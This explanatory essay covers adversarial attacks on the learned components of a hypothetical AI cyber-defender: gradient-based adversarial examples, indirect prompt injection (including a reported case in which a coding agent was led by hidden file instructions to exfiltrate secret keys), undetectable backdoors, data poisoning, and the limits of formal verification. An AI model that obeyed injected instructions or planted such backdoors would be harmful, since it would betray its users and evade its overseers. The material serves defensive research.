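# Adversarial attacks on the neural networks inside an AI defender

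## What are an AI defender's learned components, and how can an input attack them?

An AI defender is an AI system that protects its own computers, or those of the people it works for, against intelligent attackers. Suppose a very capable one guards a data centre, and all its ordinary software (the operating system, network software and access controls) has been formally verified. This means that a computer has checked a mathematical proof that each program does what its written specification requires on every possible input. The defender still has to read e-mails, log entries, files and requests from strangers, and work out which are dangerous and what to do about them. It does this with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers produced by training, and anyone on the internet can send that network a message.

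Informed people disagree about whether such a network would stay open to attack even inside an AI far more intelligent than any human. They also disagree about whether the AI could redesign itself so that hostile input never reached the network, or any other part that nobody had proved correct. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, puts the chance that nobody ever solves the general problem at roughly 35%.

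A learned component is a part of the defender whose behaviour comes from trained numbers rather than hand-written code. Untrusted input is any data whose content an attacker may have chosen or influenced. For a machine on a network, this includes nearly everything that arrives from outside.

### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network is a long calculation on a list of numbers that represent the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or a code for each word fragment in a text. The network multiplies each number by another number, called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed operation to the total (a common one replaces negative totals with zero). Many such sums, each with its own weights, make up a layer, and the results of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible label or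 a probability for each possible next word.

The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the network's answer with the desired one, and computes a number, the loss, that measures how wrong the answer was. It then calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes down what makes a message malicious. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

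Researchers can sometimes work out a network's rule after training. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, and found in one of them the few connections that decide whether a piece of program text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. These connections record which mark opened the text and copy it to the end. But the models were much smaller than leading ones, and large parts of their computation remained unexplained. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved its main effort away from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks'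 mechanisms and towards nearer-term safety work. Even on Cammarata's view, people discover the rule after training rather than specifying it beforehand, and knowing what most neurons respond to is not enough to know what the whole network will do with every input.

The defender's proofs about the surrounding program can establish that the computer multiplies and adds a learned component's weights correctly, but not that the resulting answer is right.

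### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned component give a wrong output. Some writers reserve the term for changes too small for a person to notice. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses the broader sense, which suits a defender better because an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small if no person will see the input.

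The timeline in lecture slides by Goodfellow (2016) begins with work on fooling spam filters in 2004, but the term "adversarial examples" comes from a later paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every picture and every network they studied. In one set of pictures, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich, although the alterations were hard to see.

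Random noise harms a network's accuracy far less than calculated changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits so heavy that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified about half correctly. Calculated changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

A small worked example, which follows the reasoning of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shows where the difference comes from. Take the simplest possible learned component, a single weighted sum:

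score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Let it have n = 10,000 inputs, and let the average size of a weight, ignoring plus and minus signs, be m = 0.01. Suppose the defender admits any file that scores above zero, and a hostile file scores −0.5. The attacker may change each input by no more than ε = 0.01. Where a weight is positive, the attacker raises the input by 0.01. Where it is negative, the attacker lowers the input by 0.01. Every one of these changes pushes the score up, on average by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is negligible. But there are 10,000 of them, and they all push the same way:

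change in score = ε × m × n = 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0

The file now scores +0.5 and the defender lets it in.

If the changes are the same size but a coin toss decides the direction of each, most of them cancel out. When every weight has size exactly 0.01, the typical total is 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01, which is a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. A tester who tries random variations of a file will see the score barely change and may conclude that the component is safe. The attacker's advantage also grows with the number of inputs. With a million inputs and weights of the same average size, the same change to each input would move the score by 100.

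Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real weighted-sum classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of the altered ones. (The changes in that test were larger, a quarter of the full brightness range per pixel, but people can still read such digits without trouble.)

A deep network has many layers, so the attacker cannot simply read off the sign of one weight per input. The gradient supplies the missing information. Training asks how the loss would change with each weight; an attacker asks how it would change with each input. The calculation is almost the same, and, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, the property that makes a network trainable also makes it easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

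altered input = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input x, and "sign" keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative. Their best-known picture shows a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon after each pixel changed by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

The worked example is exact for a weighted sum but only a guide for deeper networks. It assumes that a network behaves like one weighted sum near a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crosses many regions, each with a different weighted sum. The method works better than this assumption can explain, and researchers still dispute the underlying cause.

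Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. An attacker can send a defended model chosen inputs, train a substitute on its answers, build adversarial examples against the substitute, and use them on the original. OpenAI noted in 2017 that this very often succeeds. The transfer is partial and varies from case to case. In one of the digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, examples built against one small network made a second one mislabel 20% of images that it otherwise labelled perfectly, which is a high enough rate for an attacker who can try again.

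### Prompt injection

The network in the data centre would probably be, at least partly, a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens before it. Developers train such models to follow instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can try to control one by putting instructions in its input, without using gradients.

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a text into French, would drop the task if the text told it to ignore the directions and write something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named this attack prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone places text or other content in data so that a language model follows it as an instruction. At first, people mostly used it to attack a model they were using themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what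 you've signed up for*, planted instructions in material that a model would later fetch for someone else, such as a web page with text invisible to the human reader, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them. They called this indirect prompt injection. It is the form that matters to a defender, whose work is largely reading what strangers have written.

It arises because a language model receives everything as one stream of tokens. The owner's instructions, the e-mail under inspection and the model's own earlier reasoning are all in that stream, and the same weights process all of them. Developers insert markers that label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or an outside tool, and they train the model to give outside material less authority. But the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the model's architecture forces it to follow them.

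*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how markers affect a model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from that activity alone, which marker a passage carried. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when all markers were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as text from the user. The style of the words determined the result, and the labels had almost no effect. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion about roles was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. This is good evidence about the mechanism in the models they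 examined, but it does not show that every possible language model must work this way. Experimental models in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), which receive instructions and data through separate streams, resisted injection better on nearly every test, so the single stream is a feature of current designs rather than a requirement for language models.

### A flaw in code and a flaw in weights

Mixing commands with data is an old mistake. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces it to telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as voice, which let callers whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel.

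The buffer overflow is the classic example of an input attack on software. A program reserves memory for, say, 64 characters and copies in an input without checking its length. A longer input spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run, so an attacker who chooses the extra characters can control what the computer does. Although the damage can be total, an investigator can find the line that lacks a length check, a programmer can add the check, and a proof can then confirm that no input will overflow the buffer.

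SQL injection, an attack on databases, has an equally definite cure. The programmer sends the command and the user's data separately, and the database never interprets the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar cure for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists all three attacks as one family and marks the fix for prompt injection as open. Ordinary language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates code from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks even the comparison is dangerous, because it leads engineers to expect a similar cure when they may only ever be able to reduce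 the risk.

A learned flaw is hard to fix because no single weight is at fault and no line of code is missing a check. In the weighted sum above, each of the 10,000 weights contributed about 0.0001 to the attack, and each is there because it helped with ordinary files. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) makes the general point that short code patches cannot make such systems free of error. Developers can instead train the component further on examples of the attack, which shifts many weights at once. The component then handles those examples better, but developers have to test it again to find out how it behaves on attacks they didn't think to include.

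### Hijacking and misjudgement

An attack on a learned component can end in two quite different ways, and the remedies differ too.

In a hijacking, the system carries out the attacker's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes a case in which an attacker hid instructions in a code file that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then read. The agent collected secret access keys from the developer's machine and sent them out inside a routine network look-up. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly exempted the one the attacker used.

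In a misjudgement, the system still pursues its own goal but acts on a false belief or a wrong score. For example, the data-centre defender might scan incoming programs with a network that scores them for malice. An attacker could alter a hostile program, without changing what it does, until its score falls below the threshold and the defender admits it. Nobody has given the defender an order, and it is still trying to protect the machines. OpenAI's road sign illustration is also a misjudgement. With the right stickers on a stop sign, a self-driving car that is trying to obey the law could mistake it for a yield sign.

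When one component relies on another's output, whether an attack counts as hijacking or as causing a mistake can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Willison reproduces an exchange in which a user asked a language model to check whether an injection had occurred in a text, and the model answered no because the text told it to. The model was hijacked, since it followed the attacker's instruction, but a larger system that relied on its answer would only have been mistaken.

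A designer can use ordinary code outside the model to enforce a rule such as "never send access keys to an unknown address". That rule would have stopped the theft from the developer's machine, whatever the model output. A rule to protect the scanner is much harder to write, because the scanner is supposed to admit programs that look harmless, and a rule that could reliably identify the harmful ones would have made the network unnecessary.

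## What can a formal proof guarantee about a system with a neural network inside?

The defender in the data centre consists of a neural network and ordinary code that collects messages, passes them to the network and acts on the result. Proofs about the code can rule out whole families of attack. Researchers can also prove properties of networks, but so far only of networks much smaller than a leading language model, and the questions they can settle are narrower than whether a message is dangerous.

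### The code around the network

It might seem that nobody could prove a program secure without first listing every possible attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026), Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that the list is unnecessary. His reasoning is a short proof by contradiction:

1. A specification permits some behaviours and forbids others. Choose any forbidden behaviour that the programming language can express, and call it BAD.
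2. Suppose an attacker could make the program run code of the attacker's choice.
3. The attacker could then send code that carries out BAD, so there would be an input on which the program breaks its specification.
4. The proof has already established that no such input exists, so the attack in step 2 is impossible.

His example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require only that every output is positive. This rule includes nothing about attackers, memory or code, and doesn't even require correct sums. But anyone who could run code of their choice inside the service could make it return zero, so a proof that the service follows the rule excludes buffer overflows, injected database commands and any similar attack invented later.

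The proof has to describe the machine that runs the program. If it covers only the source code, a faulty compiler or processor may still let an attacker in. A specification can also omit something important. Chlipala gives the example of secrets that leak through a program's response time.

The conclusion is also only as strong as the specification. Imagine a service that runs any program a visitor sends and replaces every result that isn't positive with 1. Visitors run their own code on it, but none of them can make it return zero, so it meets the specification above. The argument therefore rules out injected code that can make the system do whatever an attacker wants, but not injected code whose effects stay within the permitted behaviour. A language model inside verified software is much like this service, because a stranger's message can work as a program and the proof limits only the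 effects it can have.

Chlipala limits his own claim in a similar way. He thinks the argument still works when a learned component is an implementation detail that the specification does not mention, even if an attacker has poisoned the component's training data. Either the component does not affect the top-level requirement, or an attacker who controlled it could break the requirement, in which case nobody could have completed the proof. The argument does not cover learned systems that are themselves relied on to meet the requirement. Much of today's AI development depends on such systems, and nobody knows how to prove in advance that they will not surprise their makers. He also expects people to give a superintelligence so much latitude that its task could not be specified concisely.

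### A correct filter that admits a hostile message

Suppose the defender filters messages with a network N, which gives each message x a score between 0 and 1. A programmer writes the code around the network, and a proof checker confirms that it meets this specification for every possible message:

the filter blocks x if and only if N(x) > 0.5

An attacker now rewords a hostile message until its score drops from 0.97 to 0.31, and the filter lets it through. The theorem is still true. It relates the filter's decision to the score, and the filter did exactly what the score called for. The owner wanted a different theorem:

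the filter blocks x if and only if x is malicious

Nobody can give the proof checker this one, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "malicious" to put on the right-hand side.

The exact wording of the first specification also matters. Computer arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", for results such as infinity minus infinity, and any size comparison involving it is false. If an attacker found a message that made the network output this value, the check for a score above 0.5 would be false, and the filter would pass the message while still meeting its specification. A more careful specification would let the filter pass a message only when the score is at most 0.5.

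The proof is still valuable. By Chlipala's argument, no message can take over the filter program, since the specification forbids some things that a hijacked program could do, such as passing a message with a score of 0.9. The filter can also output only "block" or "pass", so even an attacker with complete control over the score could only choose between those two, and could not make the filter delete a file or send out a password.

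The programmer can add hard limits and prove that they hold whatever the network outputs. The filter might have to record every decision in a log that it cannot erase, or release no more than twenty quarantined messages an hour. It is also useful to prove that the weights in memory are the ones the owner approved. Designers can extend such limits to a whole agent, so that a network's output influences very little. But a filter has to use the network's score for something, and if a single hostile message is enough to do harm, a limit of twenty an hour won't prevent that harm.

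### Exact answers and bounds

A trained network is a fixed formula, so it is a mathematical question whether any input in a given region produces an output that breaks a given rule.

The difficulty comes from the operation that replaces negative totals with zero, called a ReLU. Each weighted sum and its ReLU form a node, which is on when it passes its total along unchanged and off when it outputs zero. For any choice of which nodes are on and which are off, the network reduces to plain weighted sums, and standard methods answer the question quickly. But n nodes allow up to 2ⁿ such choices, which for 300 nodes is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to try.

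*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that avoids most of them. The program represents each node by two variables, one for the total before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and writes the network and the rule as equations and inequalities. It starts from trial values that violate some of these and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular node on and one with it off, only when repairs do not settle the question. It ends by either finding an input that breaks the rule or proving that none exists. In the worst case, this can still take impractically long. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

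They tested the program on 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes and took five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder. Among other things, they proved that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never reports it when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

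Bound propagation is a faster but inexact method. It carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a tiny network has an input x between −1 and 1. One node computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1 because the two nodes are never positive at the same time, but the method misses this because it tracks each node's range separately.

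Splitting the input range at zero fixes this. When x is between 0 and 1, the second node is off and the sum is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first node is off and the sum is again at most 1. Together, these two cases prove the rule. The best current tools work this way on a much larger scale, with tighter bounds than plain ranges, and they split the problem only where the bounds are still too loose.

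The computed range always contains every value the network can reach, so a rule proved this way is true if the tool has no bugs. Failing to prove a rule does not show whether it is true or false. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that such bounds can be very loose but work well in practice.

### How large a network can researchers verify?

An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed in July 2026. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that breaks the rule.

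| Network | Number of weights | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 proved, 77 undecided |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 proved, 29 refuted |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 proved |

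The collision-avoidance networks are the ones from 2017. Some of the questions about them originally took days to answer, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

VGG-16 is a full-size image classifier, so verification is no longer limited to small test networks. But the largest language models have trillions of weights, at least seven thousand times as many as VGG-16, and they are transformers, which are harder to verify. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Each question allowed every colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. The designers had removed the easiest questions, and the winner left more than a third of the rest undecided.

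*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that exact solvers and bounding methods so far apply only to small networks, though it predicts that checks of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, an upper limit on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Such a limit gives less protection against an attacker, who can deliberately search for those outputs.

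A superintelligent defender might do much better than these tools. Two people built Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months by having the AI programming agent Claude Code write the program. The NP-completeness result applies to the hardest networks, and a defender can train networks that are easy to verify, though at present this reduces their accuracy. One competition network, trained on small colour photographs to be easy to verify, classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% of the test images kept their correct label under changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57% and 35%.

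A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, and the textbook describes theorems that extend this classic result to networks that can be verified using simple ranges. In theory, then, a verifiable network exists for a given task, but the known construction is likely to grow exponentially with the size of the input domain, and the theorems do not provide a practical way to find a smaller one.

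A proof is also a weaker guarantee here than it is for the defender's operating system. Verification tools are large programs with bugs of their own. The organisers scored one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from another tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect. A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the designers of that test warn that it may not reveal false proofs, and the organisers scored ten of ACT's answers on other tests as incorrect. Many tools are also designed for exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, which can change the result very close to a boundary. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs, which a separate program could then check.

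### Randomised smoothing

Another method gives guarantees for networks of any size, because it uses only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier from any existing one. To label an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, labels them all with the original classifier, and returns the most common label.

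An attacker who changes the image slightly only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much, however oddly the original classifier behaves. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the attacker must go to change the winner. Let σ be the size of the noise, pA the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change for any alteration smaller than

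R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. So if σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change each of a thousand pixels by about 8 steps out of 255.

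The leading label's share of the votes shrinks gradually as the alteration grows. In this example it starts at 99%. It is still at least 91% after an alteration of size 0.5 and at least 63% after one of size 1.0, but at 1.16 it could fall to half, and the label could lose. The radius is the largest that the two probabilities alone can guarantee, because for any larger alteration, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its label.

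No one can compute pA and pB exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them from samples. The guarantee therefore has a small probability of being wrong, which the user can make as low as desired by drawing more samples. More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% of images were both correctly labelled and guaranteed at that radius. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

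### The missing definition

All these robustness certificates prove only that the label stays the same under small changes to a particular input, so the label may still be wrong. An attacker who writes to the defender also doesn't need to stay close to any earlier message. A fraudulent request for a password can be long or short, formal or friendly, in English or Korean, so no small region contains every version.

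It is hard even to define a small change to text. Nobody can add 0.3 units of noise to a word, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that mathematicians have no adequate model of the space of word fragments and changes in meaning.

The text filters in the competition are an attempt to get around this. Their designers, Casadio and colleagues, took sentences from two collections, one about users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one about medical questions. For each sentence, they generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. A language model converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around the resulting points. Competitors had to prove or refute the claim that a small network gives the right label everywhere in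 the box. They refuted 662 of the 1,080 claims. But a box can contain points that correspond to no real sentence, so a refutation does not always reveal a usable attack. Even where a proof succeeded, an attacker's new phrasing might fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

Collision avoidance differs from detecting malicious messages because its requirements are about measurable quantities. Engineers can state how close is too close, in which direction and at what speed, and a solver can check the rule for every flight condition in a given range. Whether a message is malicious depends on who sent it, what they intend and what will happen if someone acts on it. A defender could instead use a list of messages that experts have labelled, but agreement with a finite list is a test result and proves nothing about other messages. It could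 also define "malicious" by the verdict of a second network, but that network would need the same proof.

Some useful requirements do not need the full definition. A designer might require that adding a known sign of attack to a file never lowers its danger score. This rule covers all files and would stop an attacker from hiding one warning sign by adding another. The competition included rules of this type for networks that estimate the size of database queries, where a larger input must give a larger estimate. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that group of tests, whose networks have up to 37 million weights. A defender could collect many such rules, and each would remove some attacks, but a network that satisfied all of them could still misjudge a message that shows none of the known signs.

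### Proofs from an understanding of the network

The tools described so far treat a network only as arithmetic. Someone who knows how the network solves its task might be able to write a much shorter proof that covers all inputs instead of a small region. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 very small transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

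The researchers first worked out the method the networks had learned. Each network gives every number in the list roughly 3.4 times as much weight as it would give the next smaller number, then copies the number with the most weight to its output. They then turned this description into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy.

For comparison, they ran the networks on all 16.8 million possible lists, which took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave the exact average accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that used part of their understanding of the networks needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. Another proof, which relied more heavily on that understanding, needed about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

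The guarantees weakened because the explanation was incomplete. Besides the weights that carry out the method, each network has small leftover values with no visible pattern. In practice these mostly cancel out, but the proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. The same arithmetic applied to the weighted sum with 10,000 inputs, where coordinated changes had a far larger effect than random ones. In a network with many layers, the worst-case effect grows from one part to the next, until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key challenge for the approach.

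*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work using the method. It presents the method as a way to judge explanations of networks, since a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. This may be its main use for some time. The method has a further weakness as a defence, because accuracy is an average. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves room for errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and an attacker would look for those errors.

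### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone else may have trained a defender's networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest trainer could hide in a network. The paper defines a backdoor as having a secret key, and anyone with the key can slightly change any input to get the output they want. It describes two constructions, which rest on different assumptions.

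One way to plant a backdoor uses digital signatures, which let anybody check that a document came from the holder of a secret key, while only the holder can sign. The trainer adds a signature check to the network. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check sets the output. This works with any network. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as most of modern cryptography assumes, no efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the altered network behaves differently from the original. But the check itself is not hidden, so an inspector who reads the weights might notice it.

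The other construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one unless it can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. A variant for ReLU networks depends on a different hardness assumption. Neither proof covers the deep networks in use today, whose hidden layers also change during training. A superintelligence that could solve the underlying problems could also find the backdoors.

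The result implies that a fast test that approves only networks without adversarial examples would have to reject nearly all honest networks from the same training program, even if they were perfectly robust. The test would have to reject the network with the backdoor, because every input to that network has an adversarial example. If it approved the honest networks, it would tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. This doesn't apply to slow exact solvers, because the theorem concerns only efficient tests.

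More training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that further gradient training leaves unchanged. Adding random noise, as smoothing does, disables a backdoor that relies on input changes much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

The surest remedy is to control the training. A client can demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed program, as long as the client also supplies or checks the random numbers. An AI defender that trained its own networks with verified code and its own random numbers would not need to trust anyone else with this step. It would still be vulnerable to anything an attacker had planted in the training data.

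The theory is more favourable to the defender when the attack uses poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples installs a backdoor, it also learns the secret rule that triggers the backdoor, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the network will not learn it either.

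Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models, trained on the same number of examples, reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all sixteen numbers, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Kaneko assumes throughout that the defender has representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. In practice, these come from deliberate test attacks or from investigating a past attack.

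## Are adversarial weaknesses inherent in learning or a flaw of present methods?

If better training could produce a network without adversarial weaknesses, the defender would not need most of the proofs that nobody can yet supply. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. A superintelligence would probably find the right algorithm, but it could not build a robust classifier if none exists. Researchers still disagree about which explanation is right, and the answer may differ from one task to another.

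### Small errors in large spaces

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. In such a space, a set that takes up a tiny share of the volume can still be close to almost every point.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for an artificial task. The inputs are random points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Let μ be the share of the smaller sphere that it gets wrong, and n the number of dimensions. However the classifier works, the typical distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

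Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve.

To see why, we can call any direction north and measure how far north each random point lies. These heights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.018 for n = 3,072, so nearly the whole surface lies within about 0.05 of the equator. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. If the errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface, the cap therefore starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.018 = 0.042, and a point on the equator is only 0.042 away from an error. By the isoperimetric inequality, this cap is the defender's best case. If the same errors were arranged in any other way, the typical point would be at least as close to one.

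| Share of points the classifier gets wrong | Typical distance to the nearest error, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.042 |
| 1 in a million | 0.086 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.108 |
| about 1 in 10⁴³ | 0.25 |

Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart. Cutting a classifier's error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion therefore moves its nearest error from 3% of that distance to 8%. On this task, a far more capable system gains little from reducing its errors unless it eliminates them entirely.

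Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks on the task in 500 dimensions. One saw 50 million points in training and then made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a search that started from random points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. (Among 10,000 random points, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.)

The cause of the failure is easier to see in a simpler network, whose boundary is determined by exactly 500 numbers. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, it made no errors that random testing could detect, but more than 300 of the numbers were outside that range. The effects of the wrong numbers average out on a random point, but an attacker can choose a point in a direction where they don't. With an unlimited supply of fresh training examples, the same network learned all 500 numbers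 correctly and had no adversarial examples. But when the researchers started it at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because this training lowers the average loss even when that increases the worst-case loss.

So the theorem implies that any errors have serious consequences, but not that errors are unavoidable. One line of code can solve this task perfectly by computing a point's distance from the centre and comparing it with 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the task from a modest amount of data.

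### Why real data may escape the theorem

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied images as points in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. The share of its images that the classifier either gets wrong already, or would get wrong after a change of size ε, is at least

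1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, which measures how tightly the class is packed. U equals 1 if the class's images fill the cube evenly.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is at least 99.97%. A change of size 1 is tiny in 3,072 dimensions, where opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart. But suppose that images of cats use only half of the range in each dimension. U is then 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, which means changing every pixel value by a third of its full range, enough for anyone to notice. Real photographs are packed much more tightly still, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

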